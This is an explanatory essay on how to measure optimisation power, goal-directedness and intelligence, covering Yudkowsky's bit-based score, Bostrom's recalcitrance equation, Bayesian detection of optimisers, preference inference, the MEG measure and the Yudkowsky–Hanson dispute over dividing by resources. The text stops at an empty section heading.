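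Legg objected to Yudkowsky's proposal to use the number to quantify the power of a mind, pointing out that a very simple algorithm on modest hardware could achieve a massive score. This is a good objection to judging a mind by one problem, but it has less force against judging it by many problems, as a commenter called David proposed. A program that only ever moves uphill will reach the top of a single hill as surely as a cleverer program will. In a mountain range it may get stuck on a minor peak, so the cleverer program scores higher on average over many landscapes. Yudkowsky had said that whether he calls something an optimisation process depends on whether it reaches the same goal across multiple occasions and starting points.

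A later commenter called this the distinction between power and effort. A mind's power is visible in its effects on the world, whatever search method it uses. Effort depends on the method, and is roughly the number of rounds of search multiplied by the resources each round uses. The AI with the coin expends vast effort for 1 bit, while the program for the constant string gains nearly 10 million bits with almost none. Yudkowsky left effort out of optimisation power but included it in his definition of intelligence, which accounts for the resources used.

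### Bostrom's different usage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "optimization power" for something much closer to effort. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), it means the design effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, whether the effort comes from the system itself or from people outside it. He calls the system's resistance to improvement its *recalcitrance*. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, writes the relation as

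d*I*/d*t* = *O* / *R*,

where *I* is intelligence, *t* is time, *O* is optimisation power and *R* is recalcitrance. Doubling the effort doubles the rate of improvement if recalcitrance stays the same.

Bostrom uses the equation to argue that a machine's intelligence might increase very fast. Benthall sets *O* = α*I* + β, where α*I* is the system's own contribution and β is that of outsiders, such as a team of researchers. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially, because every gain increases the effort available for the next one. But Benthall notes that recalcitrance may rise too, for example if the system makes the easy discoveries first. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, growth approaches a constant rate and there is no intelligence explosion.

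A team that works for ten years without improving a system has supplied a lot of optimisation power in Bostrom's sense, but 0 bits in Yudkowsky's if the system would certainly have been just as good without the team. No formula converts one quantity into the other, and as Benthall notes, Bostrom gives no units for intelligence, optimisation power or recalcitrance.

*What is optimization power, formally?*, a 2014 post, reports that none of the index entries for the term in Bostrom's book leads to a definition. The closest thing to one is Bostrom's equation, which the post calls empty because it defines one vague term using others. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, also labels the equation "true by definition". Such a definition can still be useful if its terms can be measured separately. Engineers, for example, define electrical resistance as voltage divided by current,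 and they can measure both. Bostrom's equation would need a separate measure of design effort, which Yudkowsky's bits can't provide because they measure the result, not the work that went into it.

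## Inferring an optimiser from an improbable result, from 2008

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky argued that highly optimised events are strong evidence for optimisers that produce them. He also argued that a result's optimisation score "plugs directly into Bayesian updating", the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence.

### A lucky nephew

Suppose a city has 1,024 vacant flats and 1,024 applicants, and assigns the flats by lot. The mayor's nephew gets his favourite, which scores 10 bits, and an auditor wonders whether somebody rigged the draw for him. Before the draw, she would have put the probability of that at 1/1,000. A fair draw gives him his favourite with probability 1/1,024. She thinks a rigged one would do so half the time, because a fixer can't always get at the list. By Bayes' rule, the probability of rigging is now

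(1/1,000 × 1/2) / (1/1,000 × 1/2 + 999/1,000 × 1/1,024) ≈ 0.34.

In a million such draws, somebody might rig 1,000, and 500 of the nephews in those draws would get their favourite flat. The other 999,000 draws would be fair, and about 976 of those nephews would get their favourite by luck. So 500 of the 1,476 successful nephews, or 34%, would have had help.

The same calculation can be done in bits. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if there was an optimiser, divided by its probability if there was none. Here it is 512, or 9 bits. The auditor began with odds of 999 to 1 against rigging, which is almost 10 bits, so the evidence leaves her about 1 bit short of even odds. Suppose the nephew then gets his first choice in a separate draw for 1,024 garages, which the fixer would again manage to rig half the time. She gains another 9 bits of evidence, and the probability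 of rigging rises to 0.996.

We therefore can't work out how probable an optimiser is from the score alone. After the first draw, an auditor who had given rigging a probability of 1/10 would be 98% sure of it, while one who had started at one in a million would still put it at about 1 in 2,000.

A commenter joked that the argument gave believers in intelligent design a new principle, that a universe highly optimised for life implies an optimising agent. But an improbable result is evidence, relative to chance, for any process that makes it more probable, whether or not that process involves a mind. Natural selection makes well-adapted organisms far more probable than chance does, so their high optimisation scores are not evidence for a designer over natural selection.

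### When nobody knows the goal

The auditor knew which flat the nephew wanted. If she hadn't, she could have called any result a success by supposing that he wanted whatever he got. In Yudkowsky's example, someone tosses a coin 30 times and gets a random-looking string of heads and tails. A mind might have wanted exactly that string, in which case the result would score 30 bits, because each string has a probability of about one in a billion.

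His answer uses a version of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler explanations. In this version, the best hypothesis is the one that gives the shortest total message, which includes both the statement of the hypothesis and the description of the data given that hypothesis. Describing the string directly takes 30 bits. Saying that a mind wanted the string takes more than 30 bits, because we still have to specify the string and also have to mention the mind. We therefore have no reason to suppose that there was a mind.

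Yudkowsky argued that we use some of our evidence to infer that there is an optimiser, some to infer its goal and some to infer its strength. The hypothesis must then explain the remaining evidence, or preferably predict it in advance, well enough to make up for the evidence already used.

For example, suppose a cat sleeps each night in one of the eight flats in Ana's building. If all eight were equally likely, recording where it slept would take 3 bits a night, or 60 bits for twenty nights. But the cat always sleeps in Ana's flat. Suppose it takes 10 bits to introduce the idea that the cat has a goal, 3 bits to specify which flat it is aiming for and 2 bits to say that it always gets there. These 15 bits cover every night, so the two descriptions are equally long after five nights, and after twenty the one with the goal is 45 bits shorter.

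A weaker optimiser takes longer to detect. If the cat reached Ana's flat only half the time and otherwise slept in one of the others at random, knowing its goal would save about 0.6 bits a night, and it would take about 25 nights to recover the same 15 bits. One night would not be enough in either case. Yudkowsky similarly wrote in the discussion under his essay that, with only one problem to go on, saying "This is the goal" may be hardly shorter than saying "This is the output".

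The goal must also predict outcomes better than a mechanical description does. If a coin always lands heads, it adds nothing to say that the coin *wants* to. The same may be true of the cat if Ana's window is the only one open at night, since "it sleeps wherever it can get in" predicts the same thing.

To find out, Ana can shut the window. Suppose the cat then comes up the stairs, and comes over the balcony when she shuts the stair door. The mechanical description needs a new clause for each change, while "it is heading for Ana's flat" does not need to change. In Yudkowsky's view, goals explain a system better than mechanisms do when we can disturb it so much that we cannot predict its intermediate steps, but can still predict a narrow final outcome.

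Another commenter asked whether the principle of least action was infinitely intelligent. Physicists can use this principle to calculate how several bodies will move under gravity, by finding the path with the least "action", a quantity that depends on the bodies' energy over time. The commenter asked because they could never think of a path with less action than the actual one. By Yudkowsky's rule, the principle isn't infinitely intelligent, because the ordinary equations of motion predict the same path, and supposing that planets want to save action doesn't improve the prediction.

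Yudkowsky presented this as a rule about knowledge. A sufficiently powerful mind could predict people by modelling their brains as machinery, and might never need to suppose that they want anything. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term *intentional stance* for predicting something by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. Yudkowsky's rule is for deciding when to take this stance, and the answer may differ between observers.

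### The score as a tail probability

Suppose the clerk in Ana's housing office sometimes rigs the draw for a friend, who then always gets her favourite flat. One applicant gets her third favourite of the eight flats, which scores 1.42 bits. This is evidence *against* rigging, because a fair draw could have given her that flat and a rigged one would not.

A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* raised this problem in general form. Like a P-value, the score is based on a *tail probability*, here the probability of a result at least as good as the one observed. The commenter wanted to know how probable the observed result itself was with an optimiser and without one. If we know that any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance produces a result that good only once in 1,024 times.

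We can fix this by comparing the likelihood of the result under chance with its likelihood under an optimiser. Take a result that scores between 10 and 11 bits. Chance gives 10 bits or more with probability 1/1,024 and 11 bits or more with probability 1/2,048, so it gives a result between them with probability 1/2,048. The probability that an optimiser would give such a result depends on the kind of optimiser we assume. The last column again starts from a probability of 1/1,000 that an optimiser is present.

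| What an optimiser would score | Its probability of 10 to 11 bits | Likelihood ratio | Probability of an optimiser afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 to 11 bits | 1 | 2,048 | 0.67 |
| Anything from 0 to 128 bits, each bit equally likely | 1/128 | 16 | 0.016 |
| At least 100 bits, except for one lapse in a million to this level | 1/1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.000002 |

Every row has the same result and score, but the evidence ranges from 11 bits in favour of an optimiser to 9 bits against one.

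The commenter noticed that Yudkowsky's reasoning works if an optimiser is equally likely to exert any number of bits, and thought he should have stated this assumption. The middle row uses this assumption, and each extra bit in the score there adds exactly one bit of evidence. A result between 6 and 7 bits is neutral, and anything lower is evidence against an optimiser. The auditor's calculation avoided the problem because no flat was better than the one the nephew got, so "this good" and "this good or better" had the same probability.

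We can calculate a tail probability knowing only how likely each result is by chance. A likelihood ratio also requires us to say in advance how well an optimiser would do, and people who suspect that someone has hidden abilities can rarely say that very precisely.

### Many attempts

Now suppose that 1,024 cities hold such draws, and that every mayor has a nephew among the applicants. A newspaper searches the results for a nephew who got his favourite flat. Even if every draw was fair, its chance of finding at least one is

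1 − (1,023/1,024)¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 0.63.

If somebody rigged exactly one of the draws, the chance is 0.82. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, or 0.4 bits, so the newspaper's discovery is very weak evidence that anyone rigged a draw.

More generally, the best of *N* random tries scores roughly log₂ *N* bits. If 1,024 people try something at random, the winner will score about 10 bits, and if a million try it, about 20. We can roughly correct for this by subtracting log₂ *N* from the winner's score. A 20-bit result found by searching 1,024 cases is about as surprising as a 10-bit result in a case chosen beforehand.

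In some contests, someone is certain to get a high score. If 1,024 applicants all want the same flat, one of them must get it, and that person scores 10 bits even if the draw is fair.

The winner found by the newspaper's search is only weak evidence that rigging happens at all, but if we have other reasons to think that it does, we should suspect each winner as much as before. If we already believe that somebody rigs one draw in a thousand, we should expect about one rigged draw among the 1,024 cities, and so an average of about 0.5 nephews who won with help and about one who won by luck. About a third of the winners would then have had help, as the auditor calculated.

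In practice, nobody may know how many people tried. We hear about the Canadian who traded a red paperclip up to a house, but not about people who tried the same thing and gained little. One solution is to ask the winner to do it again. A nephew who was only lucky has a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning a second fair draw, and because we named him beforehand, his score needs no correction for the number of people who tried.

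### Why the top performer may not be the ablest

Asking for a repeat works only if the first success doesn't help cause the second. Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, studied what happens when it does. According to the website The Doctor Will See You Now, five million players each played a game of 50 rounds, and each round ended in success or failure. Either result made the same result more likely in the next round. Before the game, each player drew a level of skill and a level of dependence, which determined how much one round affected the next. The players just below the top were often more skilled than those at the top.

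Liu and Tsay (2023) later explained why in *A normative theory of luck*. In the model, skill varies less between players than the strength of this feedback does, so the most extreme results go mainly to players with strong feedback and early luck.

A simpler game with two players shows how this works. The steady player has an 80% chance of success in each round, regardless of earlier results. The streaky player has a 50% chance in the first round and then repeats the previous result 99% of the time.

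| Record over 50 rounds | Probability for the steady player | Probability for the streaky player |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 40 successes | 0.14 | 0.008 |
| All 50 successes | 0.000014 | 0.31 |

Measured against a fair coin, 40 successes score 16.4 bits and a perfect record scores 50. But 40 successes are strong evidence for the steady player, while a perfect record is overwhelming evidence for the streaky one, whose chance of success was no better than even in the first round, the only one that didn't depend on an earlier round. The perfect record is therefore worse evidence of skill despite its higher score, because the streaky player is much more likely to produce it.

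Liu and Tsay give an example from pop music, using data on 8,297 acts in the American Billboard 100 chart from 1980 to 2008. When an act reached the top 20, its next single peaked, on average, between 40 and 45. Acts that had reached positions 22 to 30 had the best prospects for their next single, and Liu and Tsay advise record companies to sign these instead.

This fits the model, but the next single's chart position measures later success, not talent. A company that wants hits may not mind the difference. Someone who wants to find the most talented musicians would need evidence that doesn't depend on popularity.

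Even without feedback, the winner may not be the best. Liu and Tsay also describe a 1991 model by the organisation theorist James March, in which firms compete to come first. With enough competitors, the winner is likely to be the firm whose results vary most, whatever its average. Similarly, Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting a rare hit can be a sign of poor judgement. For example, a manager who expects every new product to be a hit will have predicted all the hits.

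Liu and Tsay accept that copying the most successful people can still make sense, because they may be better than others as well as luckier. In their model of academic citations, moderately high citation counts are the misleading ones. The level at which success stops indicating ability therefore depends on how the field rewards success, and an observer has to study the field to find it.

### Goals and planning

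So far, the observer has either known what the agent wants or worked it out from results. But people often fail to get what they want, so an observer who sees someone take a bad flat has to decide whether she wanted it or made a mistake. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017, published 2018), Armstrong and Mindermann argue that observing behaviour and favouring simple explanations isn't enough to decide.

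They describe a person's behaviour as

π = *p*(*R*).

Here *R* is a reward function, which represents how much the person values each action in each situation. The *planner* *p* turns those values into behaviour, and includes all the person's good sense and biases. The *policy* π is what the person would do in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows all of π, so watching for longer can't help. The problem is to divide π into *p* and *R*.

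Any reward function fits any policy if we choose the right planner. For example, the cat in Ana's building has at least four possible descriptions.

| What the cat wants | How it acts on what it wants |
|---|---|
| To reach Ana's flat | Chooses routes that get it there |
| Nothing | Takes these routes regardless of what it wants |
| To take exactly the steps it takes | Takes whichever step it wants most |
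| To stay out of Ana's flat | Always does what serves its wishes worst |

All four predict the same behaviour every night, however the doors are arranged. But the cat scores 3 bits a night if Ana's flat is its favourite and 0 if it is the one it likes least.

Preferring simpler descriptions does little to rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They show that, in any reasonable programming language, descriptions like those in the second and third rows are close to the shortest possible, because a program can construct them from the policy in a few steps. The description in the fourth row is about as short as the first, since it only adds two negations that cancel out.

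They also argue that a realistic account of human goals and biases would be long. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include how strong this bias is for each person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

In practice, someone may act on the wrong goals. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, without further assumptions, any policy an assistant adopts could turn out at least half as bad as the worst possible one. They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that observation cannot supply them. They infer that people must already share such assumptions, because people often agree in their judgements of one another.

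The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the realistic description is longer than the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann present this claim as a conjecture. Human goals and biases may be complicated, but they produce the behaviour, so the shortest program for the behaviour may have to include them. A program that predicts the cat's route whichever doors are closed probably contains Ana's flat as a destination, even if we say the cat wants nothing.

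The argument may also prove too much. Physicists divide the universe's history into laws and starting conditions. Someone could equally well put the entire history into the "laws" and leave the starting conditions empty, but few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

Neither reply addresses the cat that wants to stay out of Ana's flat. Its description is barely longer than the ordinary one, and may be a few bits shorter in some programming languages.

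People, unlike cats, can also say what they want. What they say is useful evidence, but speaking is behaviour too, so an observer who relies on it has to make the modest normative assumption that people are mostly sincere and know what they want.

How much the result matters depends on why we want to know someone's goals. The essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* distinguishes Dennett's intentional stance, which we take to predict behaviour, from a stance we take to find out what people want so that we can give it to them. Yudkowsky's rule is about prediction, so we can still use it to conclude that treating the cat as an optimiser is worthwhile. To give the cat a score or to help it, we must also know which outcomes it prefers.

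### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantified Dennett's idea. Its measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is how much better a hypothesis about an agent's goal predicts its actions than random guessing does.

In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row, and a piece of cheese lies to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. To measure how strongly it pursues cheese, we first need a model of how a cheese-seeking mouse would behave. A perfect one would always go towards the cheese, but this mouse might want cheese and be imperfect at getting it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of competence, and for each they choose the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that they assume nothing else about the mouse.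 The "maximum entropy" in the name refers to this randomness.

If cheese is worth +1 to the mouse and no cheese −1, the models have the form

P(towards the cheese) = *e*^β / (*e*^β + *e*^−β),

where β measures competence. A β of 0 gives a mouse that moves at random, and the probability of going towards the cheese approaches 1 as β grows. The measure uses whichever β predicts the actual behaviour best:

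MEG = max over β of E [ Σ ( log π_β(*d* | *s*) − log (1/*n*) ) ].

Here π_β(*d* | *s*) is the probability the model gives action *d* when the agent observes *s*, and *n* is the number of actions available. The sum covers all the agent's decisions, and E is the average over the agent's actual behaviour.

For this mouse, the best model goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, as the mouse does. The average logarithm of its predicted probabilities is

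0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50,

while random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would have a MEG of 0.69. These figures use natural logarithms, and in bits they are 0.28 and 1.

Unlike Yudkowsky's score, MEG depends on how the agent responds to its circumstances. A mouse that always goes left gets the cheese half the time, and each piece scores 1 bit on Yudkowsky's measure. But the mouse's MEG for cheese is 0, because knowing where the cheese is does not help to predict where the mouse will go. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that MEG is 0 whenever an agent cannot affect what it supposedly wants. An applicant in a fair draw therefore has a MEG of 0 for getting a good flat, however good the one she gets.

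We can't tell from the measure whether the mouse likes cheese. A mouse that runs *away* from the cheese 80% of the time also has a MEG of 0.19 for cheese, because MEG measures how unlikely the performance is to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues point out that we could give such a mouse a negative score instead. That would distinguish seeking from avoiding, but only if we assume that the mouse isn't trying to get the cheese and failing. Armstrong and Mindermann say we cannot avoid assumptions of this sort.

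If we don't know the goal, we can calculate MEG for many possible goals and take the highest value. Unlike Yudkowsky's budget, this makes no deduction for how long it takes to state the goal. An earlier method by Laurent Orseau and others (2018) was closer to Yudkowsky's idea. According to MacDermott and colleagues, it gives simpler goals a higher prior probability and then calculates the probability that a system is an "agent" rather than a "device".

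Without such a deduction, the 30 coin tosses become a problem again. If possible goals include taking particular actions, every agent that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the highest possible MEG for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore leave the agent's own actions out of the goals they consider. They say that, for this reason, measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very insightful.

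They tried the measure on a simulated agent that has to cross a 4-by-10 grid without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. They first varied how often the agent acted at random, from 10% to 90% of the time. As it acted more randomly, its MEG fell towards 0, both for the real goal and for the best-fitting one.

They then made the task easier by enlarging the target from one square to as many as four. MEG for the real goal fell because more ways of behaving would succeed, which made success weaker evidence that the agent was trying. Yudkowsky's score falls for the same reason when a target grows. MEG for the best-fitting goal stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest target squares, so it looked as if it wanted those squares in particular.

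That agent appeared to have a narrower goal than it had. An agent can also appear to want something that is only a means to its goal. Suppose the treasurer of Ana's association affects repairs only through the association's bank balance. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in such a case she must appear at least as goal-directed towards the balance as towards the repairs, even if she wants the money only for repairs.

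Calculating MEG requires testing different behaviour in the agent's environment, which is easy in a simulated grid but usually impossible with a person, such as a treasurer. It may also take too much computing in complicated environments. The result depends on which variables the observer includes, so an agent may get a low score because the observer left out the variable it cares about. The title of *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) makes the stronger claim that goal-directedness itself depends on the observer.

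### Looking inside the agent

Examining an agent's internal workings gives an observer evidence that its behaviour does not. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of evidence to study a language model that had to find its way to a goal on a grid.

They compared the model's moves with the best possible ones, while varying the size of the grid, the number of obstacles and the arrangement of goals. Its performance depended on the difficulty of the task, and changes that left the difficulty the same had little effect. The model's internal representations contained a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and its moves broadly agreed with this map. When the model reasoned before moving, the representations contained less information about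 the grid's layout and more about the next move.

Such a map can help distinguish an agent's goals from its mistakes. If the agent heads for the wrong square and its map shows the goal there, it is probably mistaken about where the goal is. If the map is right and the agent goes elsewhere, it may be planning badly or may want something else. But a map alone doesn't show what an agent wants, since an agent trying to avoid the goal would also need to know where it is.

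## Intelligence, wealth and power: a dispute from 2008 to 2026

*Measuring Optimization Power* ends by defining intelligence in terms of optimisation. In the discussion under the essay, the economist Robin Hanson, who wrote for the same blog as Yudkowsky, commented that it was not yet clear how intelligence in this sense differed from wealth and power, which also let people achieve goals that were unlikely beforehand. An observer may be sure that somebody steered an outcome and still not know how. Ana could get the best flat by spotting a flaw in the draw, paying a bribe or asking her cousin, and each method scores 3 bits.

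Yudkowsky replied that he didn't equate intelligence with the bits somebody scores in one arbitrary domain, or kind of problem. He defined it as "efficient cross-domain optimization", the title of an essay he published the next day. By this definition, an intelligent agent has to succeed at many kinds of problem without using too many resources.

### Success in many domains

One example in the discussion of the new essay was a tiger, which is dangerous in a fight but helpless against somebody who leaves poisoned meat for it. A reader objected that people fall into similar traps, such as the opaque mortgage securities then causing a financial crisis. Yudkowsky thought the cases were different because the buyer of a bad security can fight back with her ordinary abilities if she thinks of it, whereas the tiger has no idea what the person is doing.

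Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had already proposed a similar definition, that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In a further essay, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky went through 71 definitions of intelligence that Legg had collected. He found the ones from dictionaries and psychologists of little use, but some from AI researchers came close to his own.

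They also gave it a mathematical form, using what the LessWrong Wiki describes as a formalisation of Occam's razor. An agent's intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ.

Here π is the agent's policy, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simpler environments count for more. Full reward adds 1/8 to the total in an environment with a 3-bit program, but only 1/1,024 in one with a 10-bit program.

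This measure differs from Yudkowsky's in two ways. The environments supply the rewards, so every agent pursues the same goals, whereas Yudkowsky scores each agent by its own preferences. It also ignores how much computing an agent uses, so an agent scores no lower for simulating every possible plan before each move. A commenter on *Optimization* raised the same objection to scores in bits. If we ignore time and resources, the "best" method is usually to search every possibility.

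Legg and Hutter's formula can be used to answer Hanson. A bank balance or a government post counts as part of the environment, and every agent is scored across the same environments, including some where it is rich and some where it is poor. Being rich in real life therefore adds nothing to an agent's score. But this answer depends on testing the agent in all those environments, which nobody can do with a person. We can observe people only with the money and friends they happen to have.

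A rich person can also succeed in many domains, because money is useful in nearly all of them. It can buy a flat, a lawyer or medical treatment. Yudkowsky's definition therefore has to rely on efficiency to distinguish a clever person from a rich one.

### Bits per dollar

In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky suggested measuring intelligence by dividing optimisation power by the resources used. A senior AI researcher had once proposed measuring an AI system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth, but Yudkowsky counted memory and processing power as resources used. He compared this to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that we should count lines of code as spent, not produced. Evolution made butterflies, which engineers can't do, but it is stupid by Yudkowsky's measure because it used so much more time and material than engineers do.

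Suppose an engineer spends $10 on a design problem and gets a result that scores 20 bits, meaning that only about one in a million possible results would be at least as good. The engineer achieves 2 bits per dollar. A thermostat that keeps a room in the better half of its possible temperatures scores 1 bit, and if it uses one cent's worth of electricity, it achieves 100 bits per dollar. By this measure, the thermostat is fifty times as intelligent as the engineer.

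Yudkowsky could answer that a thermostat works in only one domain. But an agent that did a cent's worth of work on every problem it met, gaining only the easiest bit of optimisation each time, would have a very high ratio in every domain without ever doing anything difficult.

However, later bits usually cost more than earlier ones. Suppose a machine tries random solutions, at one cent each, until it finds one that is good enough. A 1-bit result takes two tries on average and costs 2 cents, which is 50 bits per dollar. A 20-bit result takes about a million tries and costs about $10,500, or 0.002 bits per dollar. The machine uses the same method in both cases, so the ratio mainly reflects how hard the target was. It makes more sense to compare the costs of reaching the same result. The engineer got 20 bits for $10, about a thousandth of what the machine would spend.

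Yudkowsky soon conceded that dividing by resources was "a very naive method". In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, he imagined one mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both have the same ratio of bits to operations, but he thought the second was probably better designed. This fits the example of the random machine, which would need about a trillion times as many tries to add 40 bits.

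He fell back on a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of minds and leaves others unranked. One mind is more intelligent than another if it does better with the same resources. He still wanted resources to count, so that natural selection would not look as intelligent as human engineers. He argued that the engineers, given 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments, would produce things far superior to biology.

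Some pairs can't be ranked. For example, one chess program might be stronger when each has a second per move, and the other when each has an hour. A commenter raised a similar possibility about people, asking whether a human mind with ten times the memory would work better or be overwhelmed.

### Hanson's production function

Hanson thought that dividing by resources made little sense. He proposed a *production function*, an equation that economists use to relate output to inputs. For a mind, it would relate performance on a particular task to money, time, computing power and features of the mind itself. We could then see how much performance changes when only one of these changes.

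For example, suppose the production function for a certain task is

bits = skill × √dollars.

Bea has twice Carl's skill but spends more than he does.

| | Skill | Dollars spent | Bits | Bits per dollar | Bits from one more dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bea | 2 | 100 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Carl | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

Carl has the higher ratio only because he stopped spending while each dollar still bought a lot. The equation gives the right comparison, since Bea would score twice as much as Carl if they had the same budget, whatever its size.

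Yudkowsky asked whether a partial derivative, which divides a small change in output by a small change in one input, was so much less naive than dividing the totals. The last column of the table supports his doubt, because it also favours Carl. But Hanson proposed estimating the whole function, which would show Bea's advantage.

Finding the function is much harder than using it, as Hanson acknowledged. Researchers have studied how people's output on different tasks varies with IQ while other inputs stay within a normal range. Hanson considered even this difficult, and he didn't know how to extend it to arbitrary systems. That would require grouping very different tasks and inputs together and deciding which inputs count as intelligence.

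Yudkowsky's main objection was that information is harder to count than other goods. Economists can add up unlike goods because markets put a price on each, but two copies of a file are worth about as much as one. He asked how much he would have produced, and how much he would have used, if he wrote an essay by drawing on a thousand memories. A mind might also produce a scientific hypothesis, a new drug or a plan to rescue an economy. He argued that valuing these at what people will pay "just palms off the problem of valuation on hedge funds", which have to work out the value somehow and will do it badly if they are stupid.

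The same difficulty arises inside a mind. Suppose a computer program would trade two units of processing power for one unit of memory. Memory may be worth twice as much, or the program may be wasting half its processing power, and an observer who sees only the trade can't tell which. We can't use market prices to measure how intelligent a whole economy is, because the prices are a product of that economy. A more intelligent economy might have different prices, or reach its goals without money.

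Hanson answered that markets at least help people group and measure inputs, and that the problem would be harder without them. This seems right, and it also applies to Yudkowsky's measure, since dividing by resources requires a way to add them up. Each had found a serious gap in the other's proposal. Yudkowsky ended his essay by asking Hanson, or any other economist, to show how production theory could do better.

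Later writers kept parts of both ideas. In *What is Intelligence?*, Muehlhauser (2013) still used "optimization power divided by resources used" as a working definition, though he accepted that it was imprecise. That year, Yudkowsky published a report on how fast machine intelligence might grow. According to his announcement, *New report*, its central quantitative issue was the return on cognitive work when a system reinvests the gains. This is close to Hanson's framing because it concerns how output responds to an input.

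A commenter in a 2012 discussion combined the two, suggesting that more money or hardware increases an agent's optimisation power and that intelligence determines how much optimisation power the agent gets from them. In the table, intelligence would then be the number in the "skill" column. He added that somebody with more money than he can usefully spend has not become stupider. Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky's ratio didn't imply that he had, because it counts only the resources the task needs. A person who can solve a problem for $5 can still do so after receiving a million.

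### A password, a disk and a telephone

Readers of the original essays also tested the definitions on cases. In one, a fool learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The commenter who proposed it thought the fool now had vastly more optimisation power than Einstein, though nobody would call him more intelligent. The fool's advantage came from knowing useful actions that would not occur to Einstein, most of which started with logging in to the account, and not from social status or brute force.

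Comparing people with equal resources handles this case well. If Einstein learns the password too, the fool loses his advantage. Another commenter noted that IQ tests are similar, because they fix the time and forbid mechanical aids.

Under Legg and Hutter's formula, knowing the password adds almost nothing to the fool's score. A random password of 20 keyboard characters takes about 131 bits to specify, so an environment in which that exact password opens the account is very complex and has a tiny weight. The fool does very well in that environment but poorly in the others.

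*Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, an essay on LessWrong, calls this sort of advantage "keyholder" power. A rich man can move money because banks and companies respond to his passwords, his documents and his face. In fantasy stories, the rightful king can open a gate because somebody long ago arranged for it to open to him. The essay describes intelligence, by contrast, as an ability to gain access that nobody meant to grant, as a hacker does.

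The essay also warns against treating intelligence as the rate at which power grows. People who already have assets find it much easier to get more, so to a first approximation power grows in proportion to itself:

dP/dt = *k*P.

If *k* is 5% a year for both, somebody with $10 million gains about $513,000 in a year, while somebody with $1,000 gains about $51. To gain as much as the first person that year, the second would need a *k* of about 624%, roughly 125 times as large. A very clever newcomer might manage it, but according to the essay, probably no individual in recorded history has made such a drastic and rapid jump, and it may get harder as people put more of the world behind locks. The essay still predicts that a mind far enough ahead of everyone else could do it.

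The password gives power to somebody without much intelligence. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined the reverse, a brilliant artificial mind that runs on a disk with sensors and a power supply but no internet connection, no robot arm and nobody to talk to. It scores 0 bits because it cannot change anything outside itself. He argued that treating intelligence as optimisation would mean denying that this mind was intelligent.

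When somebody raised a similar problem about the chess computer Deep Blue, another commenter asked how we could distinguish a Deep Blue with no outputs from a heavy metal box. One commenter joked that a tree near his home was an excellent chess player, if only it had some way to communicate. We can answer both by connecting a screen. Deep Blue would then play chess and the tree would not, and that difference existed before we connected the screen. The disk case is therefore an objection to judging intelligence by the results a mind achieves, but not to judging it by the results the mind would achieve if it could act. The older debates about social power also involved this distinction between having an ability and using it.

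One commenter tried to remove the conflict altogether with a third suggestion, that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence. Instead of making an iPhone yourself, you could buy one that clever engineers had designed. On this view the phone is still a product of intelligence, though not the buyer's.

Yudkowsky had made a similar point in the comments on *Optimization*. A reader there said that with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard he might manage to build a motor vehicle, but that on a desert island he could probably build only a litter, or perhaps a wooden bicycle. He wondered whether it made sense to call one person a powerful optimiser when so much depended on the society around him. Yudkowsky replied that this was one reason he spoke of "optimization processes". He gave the example of a nuclear power plant, which takes an economy and a history of science to produce, although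 a good deal of the extra effort comes at the end.

This fits the telephone, but not everything that money buys. If Ana outbids a rival for a flat with a river view, she gets it because the seller accepts her money and the law protects her purchase. She hasn't hired anyone's intelligence to improve the flat or the river. Wealth is partly a claim on other people's abilities and partly a claim on scarce things, and only the first is outsourced intelligence.

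### Patel and Stalin

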